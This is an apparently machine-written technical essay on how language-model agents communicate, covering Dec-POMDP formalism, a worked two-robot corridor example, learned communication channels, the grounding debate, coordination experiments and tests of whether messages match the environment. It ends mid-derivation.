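# Language-model agents that talk to each other: what pretraining provides, what it does not guarantee, and how to add grounding and control

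## Agents, environments and messages: the basic terms and a small example

A multi-agent system consists of several agents in a shared environment. An agent is a program or machine that chooses its own actions. Examples of such systems are warehouse robots, cars at a junction and software assistants that work on the same code. What happens next depends on the actions of all the agents, but usually no agent sees everything relevant to its own choice. This is called partial observability, and it is the main reason for agents to send each other messages, since one robot can see what another cannot.

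For a long time, engineers either wrote the message format by hand or let agents develop their own code during training. Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots, offer another option because they already produce ordinary language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM agent as a model plus a "harness", the computer code that writes the model's prompts, runs external tools and feeds the results back to the model until the task ends. Two such agents can exchange English sentences without being trained together, but those sentences may not be true of the agents' environment, and exchanging them may not improve the results.

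### Two robots and a corridor

Robot B wants to drive through a one-lane corridor that only Robot A can see. The corridor is clear with probability 0.7. B gains 10 if it enters when the corridor is clear, loses 40 if it enters when the corridor is blocked, and gets 0 if it waits.

Without a message, B's expected reward for entering is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5. B therefore always waits and receives nothing, even though the corridor is free 70% of the time.

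Now let A send "clear" or "blocked" before each decision, and let B obey. Write *a* for the accuracy of the messages, the probability that a message matches the corridor, and assume that *a* is the same whether the corridor is clear or blocked. B then enters a clear corridor with probability 0.7*a* and a blocked one with probability 0.3(1 − *a*), and each decision is worth

0.7*a* × 10 − 0.3(1 − *a*) × 40 = 19*a* − 12.

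| Accuracy *a* | Decisions in which B enters a blocked corridor | Average value per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 3% | 5.1 |
| 0.8 | 6% | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 9% | 1.3 |
| about 0.63 | 11% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 15% | −2.5 |

Below an accuracy of 12/19, or about 0.63, obeying A is worse than waiting. A channel can be right more often than not and still do harm, because a false "blocked" forgoes a gain of 10, while a false "clear" leads to a loss of 40. For the same reason, a single accuracy figure can mislead when the two error rates differ. A sender that always reports "clear" is right 70% of the time, but obeying it means always entering, which yields an average of −5 rather than the 1.3 in the table. Entering is better than waiting only if the probability that the corridor is clear, *given* a "clear" message, is above 0.8.

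### The formal model

Researchers usually describe such problems as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the present actions, and not on how things got there. The plain Dec-POMDP has no set of messages, as *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) points out, so one has to add it. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, do this for two agents with the tuple

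⟨S, A₁, A₂, Σ, C, P, R, Ω₁, Ω₂, O, T⟩.

- S is the set of states the environment can be in. The corridor has two, clear and blocked.
- A₁ and A₂ are the actions open to each agent. B can enter or wait; A only watches.
- Σ is the alphabet of messages, here "clear" and "blocked".
- C is the cost of sending a message. Silence is free in the model, and in the corridor so is everything else.
- P gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions. These are the environment dynamics. In the corridor the next state is clear with probability 0.7 whatever the robots do, which is about as simple as dynamics get.
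- R is the reward, a single number for the team as a whole: 10, −40 or 0.
- Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the observations each agent can receive.
- O gives the probability of each pair of observations. A's observation always matches the corridor, and B's is always blank.
- T is the horizon, the number of time steps.

In each cycle an agent acts, then observes, then may send a message, so A's report arrives in time for B's next decision. A solution is a joint policy, which gives every agent one rule for choosing actions and another for choosing messages. Both rules take as input the whole sequence of observations the agent has made and messages it has received.

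Later papers change the notation more than the idea. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that much of what follows draws on, allows any number of agents. It also adds γ, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and gives each agent a function that combines incoming messages before it acts. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) adds a switch for the link between each sender and receiver, set to 1 when the link works and 0 when it is lossy.

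In this model, a message reaches the receiver as one more observation, as *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) puts it. It does not itself move the robot or unblock the corridor, so apart from any penalty for sending it, a message can affect the reward only through what some agent does afterwards. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024) notes that if agents could use messages to share all their actions and observations perfectly and without penalty, the team would face the problem of a single decision-maker with pooled information. Without such sharing, finding the best joint policy over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, whether or not agents can send messages, so no algorithm can solve it in general in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In practice, people look for a good policy rather than the best one, mostly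 by training it.

### Policy, reinforcement learning and pretraining

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action or message. "Enter on 'clear', otherwise wait" is a complete policy for B. Larger environments have too many possible histories to list, so a neural network computes the choice, often as a set of probabilities from which the agent samples. An LLM agent's policy is the model and its harness together. The harness writes observations and incoming messages into a prompt, the model produces text, and the harness turns that text into an action or passes it on as a message.

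Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to increase the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is the sum of present and future rewards, with each later reward weighted by a higher power of γ, a number between 0 and 1. Many methods also learn a value function, which estimates the return that will follow a given action in a given situation. If B learned this way without messages, its estimate would settle near −5 for entering and at 0 for waiting, after many collisions. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) applies RL to several agents in one environment. It is harder, partly because each agent's learning changes the conditions under which the others learn. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Huang and Pompili, 2024) divides the older MARL methods into those that train agents to coordinate without messages at run time and those that train them to communicate.

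Pretraining, by contrast, adjusts a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text, before any training on tasks. The only error is the gap between the predicted token and the one that came next, and the model has no reward and no environment to act in. The text may include many sentences about blocked corridors, but nothing in the procedure ties the word "blocked" to the state of a particular corridor when A sends it.

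### Grounding, control and reliability

Grounding, control and reliability are easy to confuse when a team of agents seems to be talking sensibly. *Grounding* means that a message depends on the actual state and dynamics of the environment, so that it is true when sent and useful when read. *Control*, in the engineering sense, means steering the state of an environment towards a goal and within limits, as an autopilot does. *Reliability* means getting an acceptable result consistently across repeated runs, rewordings and long tasks.

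Each of these properties can be present without the others. If A always reports the corridor correctly and B waits regardless, the messages are grounded but don't affect what B does. If A always sends "blocked" and B always obeys, there is never a collision, so the team is perfectly reliable by that standard even though its messages carry no information. A team may also get B through the corridor in a demonstration, then fail on the same corridor after someone rephrases B's instructions. Reliability in this sense is a measured property, whereas a guarantee is a property proved to hold under stated assumptions.

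Authors use "grounded" both for words that have a settled meaning in human language and for messages that are connected to the environment. Chen and colleagues write early in their survey that natural language gives agents a "semantically grounded interface", and a few pages later they call LLM communication "weakly grounded". The two descriptions are consistent, because a message such as "The corridor is clear" has a settled meaning but may still be false. In what follows, "grounding" always refers to the environment.

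### Learned channels before language models

Before LLMs, the main alternative to a hand-written protocol was a learned channel. Agents trained together developed their own code of vectors or symbols, with no meanings fixed beforehand. Later work followed the approach of two systems from 2016.

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the difficulty of learning a shared code by trial and error. A useful message earns a reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly. Otherwise the sender gets no reward and stops using the message, so the agents seldom find a working code. The paper's method, DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning), connects the agents during training by passing the message as a real number from the sender's network into the receiver's. Backpropagation, the standard procedure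 for training neural networks, can then compute how a small change in that number would alter the receiver's error, and it adjusts the sender accordingly. After training, the agent instead sends a 1 if the number is above zero and a 0 otherwise. Noise added during training pushes the numbers towards two extremes, so little information is lost in the rounding.

Foerster and colleagues tried DIAL on a riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time, at random, and can communicate only through a light switch. Any prisoner may declare that everyone has been there. A correct declaration frees them all and scores 1; a wrong one scores −1. With three prisoners, both DIAL and a simpler method that learned messages by trial and error found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes. With four, DIAL did best when all agents shared one network, while the trial-and-error method with separate networks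 could not beat agents that had no messages. The researchers had to sample 1,000 episodes of the three-prisoner game and extract a decision tree from them to find out what the switch meant. From the third day on, its position showed whether one or two prisoners had already visited.

*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) describes CommNet, a system in which each agent receives the average of the other agents' internal vectors before it acts. Training determines what those vectors contain. The main test was a simulated road junction with up to ten cars, each of which saw only the cells next to it and could either advance or brake. A run failed if any two cars collided within 40 steps. With the best type of network, cars without messages failed in 9.4% of runs and CommNet cars in 1.6%. Even when they could see no other cars, CommNet cars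 succeeded in about 90% of runs. Sukhbaatar and colleagues could only partly interpret the messages. Most were close to zero, but in a separate experiment with only two cars on the road, a few clusters coincided with one car being at a certain place and the other braking.

So the codes worked, but people could read them only in part and after the fact. Agents also struggle to understand codes they did not learn together. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020), pairs trained independently on the same task developed very different codes, and agents found it much harder to communicate with a new partner than with their old one. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) paired agents from separate training runs, including DIAL agents, and every pairing did markedly worse than teams that had trained together. The same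 paper compared the messages that different agents in a single DIAL team sent when given identical observations, using a version of DIAL in which each agent learns independently. On a scale where 1 means the same message, the scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 across three tasks. Since the entries of these messages all lie between 0 and 1, even unrelated messages would score well above zero, so the teammates had hardly agreed on a code.

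Suppose that, in the corridor example, A comes from a training run in which 1 means "clear", and B from a run in which 1 means "blocked". Each robot earned the full 7 per decision with the partner it trained with. Together they have an accuracy of 0. B enters exactly when the corridor is blocked, and each decision is worth −12.

### The trade that language models reverse

In their February 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues describe this history as a trade-off between two sets of strengths. Learned channels get their meaning from interaction with the environment, and reward shapes their form. They are grounded and directly relevant to control, but they are opaque and tied to one task and one team. Pretraining gives LLMs messages that people and unfamiliar agents can read, but the link to environment dynamics is weak and nothing guarantees control. The survey rates the interpretability of LLM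 messages as high on the surface but "uncertain at control level". This distinction seems right, because someone can fully understand a sentence without knowing what the receiver will do with it. Hybrid systems, which combine a language model with a policy or value function trained by RL, are meant to have both sets of strengths. Usually, the language model handles planning and negotiation, and the trained policy handles moment-to-moment control.

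This thesis is based on about 400 works, not on an experiment. The cross-play results above support the half about learned channels, at least for channels that nobody has trained towards human language, though how far MARL itself offers guarantees is open to dispute. The half about language models is less secure because the survey states that it reflects the literature up to August 2024, and the models have changed a great deal since then. In the corridor example, any partner can read an English "clear", but the message is still worth only 19*a* − 12, and the partner cannot infer *a* from how fluent the message is.

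## What pretraining supplies to an agent that has to communicate

Agents that learn a communication channel from scratch have to work out together what its signals mean. Language models trained on roughly the same text start with similar writing habits, learned from a very large number of people, which is why two agents from different developers can exchange usable sentences straight away.

### How predicted text becomes messages

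To predict the next token, the model assigns a probability to every possible one, and pretraining adjusts the model's weights to make the real one more probable. For a document of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the quantity to be minimised is the cross-entropy loss

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ),

where θ stands for the weights. If the model gave the real next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.01 it adds 4.6.

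To predict a large body of human text well, a model has to learn regularities that a communicating agent can use, including how people use words. People write "blocked" in some contexts and "clear" in others, and a model that confuses the two predicts badly. Two models that both predict well therefore use these words in much the same way.

Pretraining text also contains dialogue, in which answers tend to follow questions, and compliance or an excuse tends to follow a request. When a character writes "I'll do the upstairs rooms", later sentences usually treat that character as committed to doing them. Philosophers of language call asking, informing and promising speech acts, and training on the same loss teaches a model their usual wording and what usually follows them. Recipes, manuals and travel reports supply general knowledge for planning, for example that plates are probably in a kitchen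 cupboard.

RL agents lack this pretrained knowledge. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (Vaithilingam Sudhakar, 2024) notes that agents trained on two-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game, must train from scratch to play with three players. A language model can at least attempt the three-player version from a written description.

With pretraining alone, a model continues documents. Given "Is the corridor clear?", it may well produce three more questions, as in an exam paper. Instruction tuning trains it to respond to the request instead. Developers first train the model on requests paired with good replies, using the same kind of loss as in pretraining. People then usually compare alternative replies, and RL shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. The first step can be small because the model has already learned the language in pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions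 with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts for it. The resulting model answers questions, keeps to an assigned role and writes in a requested format, all of which a harness depends on. People and agents it has never worked with can read its messages, though later training for reward can make them less readable.

### What the loss does not score

The formula contains tokens and weights, and nothing from the Dec-POMDP.

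Suppose the training text contains many reports that begin "I looked down the corridor and it was", of which 70% continue with "clear" and 30% with "blocked". The best possible prediction from those opening words alone is 0.7 for "clear" and 0.3 for "blocked", with an average loss of about 0.61. If Robot A runs this model without a camera feed and samples its reports from it, A sends "clear" 70% of the time whatever is in the corridor. If B obeys, it enters a clear corridor in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of decisions and a blocked one in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%, so each decision is worth 4.9 − 8.4 = −3.5. The team would do better if A sent nothing, even though the model predicts corridor reports as well as possible.

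Pretraining still gives a model some tendency to write true reports. People mostly write what they believe, and a report usually agrees with the evidence earlier in the same document, so a model lowers its loss by learning to match reports to evidence. If the harness adds "camera: crate at 3 metres" to the prompt, A will very probably write "blocked". But the model has only learned to agree with the text in front of it. If the camera frame is a minute old, or comes from the corridor next door, A's message can match the prompt and still be false.

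The pretraining loss also doesn't measure how well a model predicts the effects of its own actions. A training document is complete before training starts, so the model's predictions never affect what comes next. Suppose warehouse reports mention a horn mainly just before a collision, because drivers sound it when it is almost too late. The word "horn" then predicts a collision, even if sounding the horn prevents some. A large model will also have trained on texts that explain what horns are for, but the loss never compares its prediction with what happened after the model itself sounded a horn.

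A language model trained to predict actions instead of words still learns to imitate the choices in its training data. Vaithilingam Sudhakar fine-tunes GPT-2, an early language model, to choose moves in games by minimising −E[log p(A | S)], where E is the average over recorded pairs of a state S and an action A. The formula does not include the next state or the game score.

Transcripts contain many listeners' replies, such as "Thanks, I'll go round", so a model learns what people write when they have understood a message. The training loss on that reply is the same whether or not the writer then did what they said.

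Instruction tuning only partly closes these gaps. Raters can mark down a reply they recognise as false, but they judge it on a screen and have not seen the corridor. They also usually judge answers to users rather than messages to other agents. Developers now add RL on tasks with checkable results, such as code that must pass tests, and some may train a model to work with copies of itself. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) described many multi-agent systems of the time as elaborate prompting and predicted that this would not last. The performance of a finished 2026 model therefore reflects all of its training, not just pretraining.

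### An early team of household agents

CoELA is a cleaner case because its language model had no training on the task or with its partner. *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, which surrounds GPT-4 with modules for perception, memory, communication, planning and execution. At each decision, one call to the model drafts a message, and another chooses an action from a written list that includes sending the draft. In one of the two test environments, a pair of agents did chores such as setting a table in a simulated home. Neither could see the whole home, and sending a message used up a time step.

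When agents received a symbolic description of the rooms, a single agent with a conventional hand-built planner needed 111 steps on average. Two of these agents, working without messages, needed 75. Two CoELA agents needed 57, and a pair with one of each needed 59. With camera images, the advantage was smaller, with two CoELA agents needing 92 steps and two conventional agents needing 103.

Little of the saving came from talking. When Zhang and colleagues switched off messages between two CoELA agents, the number of steps hardly changed. They suggested that the overhead of sending messages and the ambiguity of language had cancelled out the benefit. Most of the saving seems to have come from using general knowledge about homes to plan. Messages mattered more with human partners. The pairs were slower without them, and people rated their trust in the agent at 6.3 out of 7 when it talked and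 4.7 when it did not.

### Unfamiliar partners

If pretraining gives every agent the same conventions, agents that have never met should work well together, which researchers call zero-shot coordination. Whether they do depends a good deal on the task. In *LLM-Coordination* (2025), Agashe, Fan and colleagues tested language-model agents in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen, and Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only restricted hints. In Overcooked, where common sense about cooking helps a lot, agents built on GPT-4 Turbo did about as well as specialised RL agents or better, and they coped better with unfamiliar partners. They scored far below the specialists in Hanabi, where success depends on working out why a partner gave a particular hint.

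In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) reduce the difficulty to a game with one light bulb. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob by switching the light on or leaving it off, with no penalty. She can also remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a joint reward of 1. Bob then either guesses the animal, for +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and takes 0.5.

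If both players already know that "on" means cat, signalling earns 10. Without an agreed code, Bob is as likely to read the light the wrong way as the right way, so signalling earns 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 on average. Removing the wall always earns 10 − 5 = 5. The prompts told the agents to aim for a high score with independently developed partners, so Alice should not assume an agreed code and should remove the wall.

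Most pairs of different models scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro always used "on" for cat, which worked with a copy of itself. In one failed game, its partner was GPT-5.2, which took "on" to mean dog. Each model's written reasoning described its own choice as usual or natural. When Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same game state 100 times, several models playing Alice switched the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so the signal carried no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy.

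Relabelling the signals as red and blue light, or translating the game into German, also changed the models' choices, although the payoffs stayed the same. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made things worse, and GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%. In tests where each model played with a copy of itself, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of nine small games.

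Most of the models in these experiments are about a year old, and results from the newer ones are mixed. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the wall more often, while GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2.

The bulb game is hard partly because the players cannot use English. If Alice could type "cat", there would be nothing to solve. The result therefore shows how little the models have to fall back on when a signal lies outside their shared vocabulary, and is not evidence against that vocabulary. Real teams produce many such signals. For example, one agent may take an unanswered message to mean "agreed" while another takes it to mean "still thinking", and the pretraining text does not settle which is right for this team. Hayler and colleagues address this by giving all agents the same short written statement of general coordination principles. With it, the agents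 in the bulb game consistently took the safe 5, and the statements also helped in a range of other environments.

Free use of English does not ensure that agents pool what they know, either. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports a test in which four agents discussed a choice, such as whom to hire, and then voted. The facts they all held favoured the wrong option, while the decisive facts were spread among individual agents. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups of other Claude models did so in 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The language was adequate in every group, but groups chose wrongly when agents did not volunteer a private fact, or did not press it once the others seemed to agree.

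### The largest teams of 2026

By contrast, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The first human proof, from 1995, is 129 pages long. The agents wrote theirs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

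The team's proof came two months after the first complete Lean proof of the theorem, which Anthropic published in September. Dozens of agents wrote that first proof over 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens, and it was 13 million lines long. The 1,000 agents used a third as many tokens, and their proof was a seventh as long.

The September team's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The work recovered when the researchers moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of all the statements to be proved and the dependencies between them. Any agent could then look up what was ready to work on instead of relying on what other agents had told it.

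Within that structure, messages between agents clearly helped. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a selection of reasoning excerpts from the run, agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's argument about the denominators in certain series. The second agent worked through the algebra, agreed and dropped its planned route, though this was a claim it could verify with a few lines of calculation.

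For the November run, Martin and colleagues took away Prove2Me and the researcher's steering. A fair amount of support remained:

- The agents received 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones), a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas already proved in the earlier run.
- One agent was the lead and assigned work to the other 999, which had instructions to ask it when a task was unclear.
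- A shared database held claimed tasks, notes and finished work, and a shared repository held the Lean files.
- Each agent could run Lean on its own work, and a grader checked whatever reached the main branch.
- A classifier examined every command and file edit before it ran, a monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards, and the harness sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining.

The Lean checks matter most for judging what this success implies about communication, because an agent that wrongly announced "lemma 31 is proved" could waste other agents' time but could not get a false lemma past the checker. Every agent could also inspect the environment directly, since it consisted of text. Robot B has neither advantage, since it can't see the corridor and a wrong "clear" incurs a penalty of 40 before anyone checks it.

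Software teams fall in between, because programs can be run and tested but a design can't be proved right. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in usage, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel on three types of processor. This goal is directly testable, since one can run the compiler on Linux and see whether it builds.

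Anthropic's August study used a vaguer goal. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to write a text-based fantasy game, with a forum for discussion and a shared repository. The games were all bad. Agents built on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept proposing changes that conflicted with one another and then abandoning them. Those built on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by staying out of each other's files. Only agents built on Sonnet 5 had a high rate of accepted changes while really sharing code. Assigning roles in the prompt, or naming one agent as chief executive, made little difference, so hierarchy by itself probably doesn't explain the Fermat result.

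The same study got better results on a task that is easy to divide. A group of 45 agents with a forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and found 266, while agents working separately found 21 using about a quarter as many tokens. About half of the group's finds were outside the directories the separate agents were told to search. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw, so it is hard to tell how much the forum contributed.

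When agents depend on one another, builders tend to move the important facts out of the conversation. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, found that planning agents in its swarms sometimes had conflicting ideas about the same project and undid each other's changes, so it had them record decisions in shared design documents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user and shared something such as a budget or a group food order. In all four of its environments, the group did worse than one agent serving everybody, much as pairs of coding agents have done worse than one agent alone. In the food-order environment, the agents could read English but evidently did not always read their messages before ordering, and one thing that helped was blocking them from ordering until they had.

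### Do the words refer to anything?

Some philosophers and linguists would see a more basic problem, which is that a model trained on text has no idea what a corridor is. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who interpret them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. He proposed connecting basic symbols to the ability to pick out their objects through the senses. Other symbols could then build on those, so that someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description.

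Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar worry about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which normally concerns something outside language. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually cuts in to impersonate one of them. It manages small talk, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They do not extend this conclusion to training that pairs text with images or other signals.

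Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, first circulated in 2023. They distinguish five meanings of grounding and argue that the dispute is about one of them, whether a model's internal states refer to things in the world. On the theories of representation they favour, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and the system acquired the state because it carries that information. Text can carry such information indirectly, since people wrote it in response to the world. Training on human preferences then adds standards that concern the world, such as factual accuracy. They argue that pretraining alone may be enough in limited domains. A frequently discussed candidate is a network trained only on lists of Othello moves, whose internal states track the pieces on the board. *The Vector Grounding Problem* also argues that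 a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

The prediction in the bear example has not held up, because current models readily answer such questions. This weakens the suggestion that text contains too little about sticks and bears to be useful. It does not refute the argument's definition of meaning, and someone who accepts that definition can still say that the model gives good advice without understanding it. Mollo and Millière's case depends on a theory of representation that many philosophers reject. I can't think of an experiment on a team of agents that would settle the matter.

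Someone building the team doesn't have to settle this debate. If Mollo and Millière are right, A's word "corridor" refers to corridors, but "The corridor is clear" can still be false. If Bender and Koller are right, A's words mean nothing to A, but B still earns the full 7 per decision as long as A sends "clear" exactly when the corridor is clear, just as it would from a light wired to a sensor. In both cases, the value of the message depends on how closely it matches the corridor's current state. That depends on the model, and also on A's camera, the age of the last frame and how the harness describes that frame.

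## Testing whether messages match the environment

A message can fail to match the environment because the sender is wrong about the present state, or is right about it but wrong about how it will change. "The corridor is clear" is a claim about the state, while "It will still be clear when you get there" is a claim about the dynamics. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) gives another example of a claim about the dynamics, in which someone warns a cargo robot that the floor is slippery, so anything it pushes will slide faster than usual.

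A message has *state grounding* if it depends on the present state, and *dynamics grounding* if it depends on how that state changes, with and without the agents' actions. An agent can have either one alone. If Robot A has a good camera but no information about how often people move crates, it can report the corridor correctly but can't say how long the report will stay accurate. Chen and colleagues also list partial observability and random dynamics as separate sources of uncertainty. Even a perfect report of the present state removes only the uncertainty from partial observability.

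### Scoring reports against a log

The simplest test compares A's reports with what was true when A sent them. A simulator can log the true state directly. In a physical warehouse, the tester needs a separate instrument, such as a light barrier across the corridor. The log should also keep the text that the harness put in A's prompt. The fault lies with the camera or the harness if the prompt described the corridor incorrectly, and with the model if the message doesn't match the prompt.

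When one state is common, raw agreement makes the sender look better informed than it is. The language model that sampled its reports without a camera feed would still match the state of the corridor 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. B needs a "clear" message to be right with probability above 0.8, so that is the figure to test, and establishing it takes a fair amount of data. If 85 of 100 "clear" reports are right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.92, so obeying A could still be worse than waiting. With 340 right out of 400, the lower end rises above 0.81.

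A sender can also score well by relying on something that only correlates with what it reports. If the corridor is usually clear in the morning and the prompt includes the time, A may be using the time instead of the camera reading. The tester can check this by editing logged prompts and running them again. The message should change when the tester replaces "camera: crate at 3 metres" with "camera: no obstacle", but not when the tester changes only the time.

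### Asking for the next state

Researchers call a system that predicts the next state from the present state and an action a world model. Text games are convenient for testing one because the game program holds the complete state and can supply the right answer. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, collected 76,369 transitions from 31 such games and split each one into two stages:

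s_act = F_act(c, s, a)

s′ = F_env(c, s_act)

Here *s* is the present state, *a* is the action and *c* is a written description of the task and the game's rules. F_act gives the direct effect of the action, and F_env gives what the environment then does by itself. If a player turns on the tap above a cup, F_act gives the change to the tap and F_env gives the filling of the cup. The same split works for any agent, with one question about the state after an action and a second about the state if nobody then does anything.

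GPT-4 received the true present state before every prediction. It got at most 77.1% of the direct effects of actions right, but at most 49.7% of the changes that the environment made by itself. When it had to predict both stages at once, its best score was 59.9%, and it often got the direct effect right but predicted that nothing else would change. This weakness matters for a robot team because people move crates whether or not a robot acts. Without the written rules, GPT-4's best score on the environment's own changes fell to 24.4%.

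These scores rightly cover only transitions in which something changed, because an overall average can hide a failure to predict changes. Suppose that a clear corridor becomes blocked at the next step with probability 0.06, and a blocked one becomes clear with probability 0.14. In the long run it is still clear 70% of the time, as before, but now its state tends to persist from one step to the next. A predictor that always answers "no change" is right 0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.86 = 92% of the time and misses every change. In *RLVR-World* (2025), a model trained with RL on the same kind of game transitions was right 57% of the time overall, with 74% accuracy where the state stayed the same and 33% where it changed.

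The corridor is also random, unlike most of these games, so the right answer to "Will it still be clear?" is a probability, 0.94. A tester should ask for probabilities and score them with a measure such as cross-entropy loss.

Wang and colleagues warned that errors accumulate. With 59.9% accuracy per step, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is 0.599¹⁰, or less than 1%. This calculation assumes that something changes at every step and that early errors continue to matter. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested single steps in five text environments and then measured longer sequences directly. They compared finished commercial models with small open models that they had fine-tuned on tens of thousands of recorded interactions. The table gives the share of next states that each model predicted exactly.

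| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

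Exact matching counts a correct prediction as wrong if it is worded differently. This probably explains why GPT-5 scored 13% on SciWorld without examples, well below the much weaker GPT-4o mini, but 49% with three. Three examples are too few to teach a model much science, but they can show it how the environment words its replies. The ALFWorld and SciWorld tests were also easier than B's task, because the model started with a full description of the initial state, including things an agent could not see.

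To test longer sequences, Li and colleagues had agents work through whole tasks inside the fine-tuned model's simulation, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the resulting success rate by the agents' success rate when they worked in the real environment directly. Averaged over seven agents, the ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop, where search results are hard to predict. So errors need not compound nearly as fast as 0.599¹⁰ suggests, at least for a model trained on the environment. But a high ratio doesn't imply a high success rate. GPT-4o mini had a ratio of 1.00 in ALFWorld because it succeeded in 7.69% of tasks either way.

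An accurate prediction is useful only if it helps an agent make a better choice. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, treats accuracy and usefulness as separate questions. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and the agent can't undo it. When agents could simulate the purchase first, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks, but only to 25.6% with up to fifty. GPT-5 gained about two points from two checks. *WMLLM* (September 2026) still describes language models as predicting well over short stretches but with limited consistency over longer ones, unless they have extra structure or supervision.

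### Delaying the messages

A delay test holds each message back from the receiver for a known number of steps. In the original corridor, where each step was independent of the last, a message was worthless after one step. With the new transition probabilities, it loses its value gradually.

Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the corridor is clear *k* steps after a true "clear" report. At each step, a clear corridor stays clear with probability 0.94 and a blocked one clears with probability 0.14, so

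*p*ₖ₊₁ = 0.94*p*ₖ + 0.14(1 − *p*ₖ) = 0.14 + 0.8*p*ₖ.

Starting from *p*₀ = 1, this gives *p*ₖ = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8ᵏ. Entering is then worth

10*p*ₖ − 40(1 − *p*ₖ) = 15 × 0.8ᵏ − 5.

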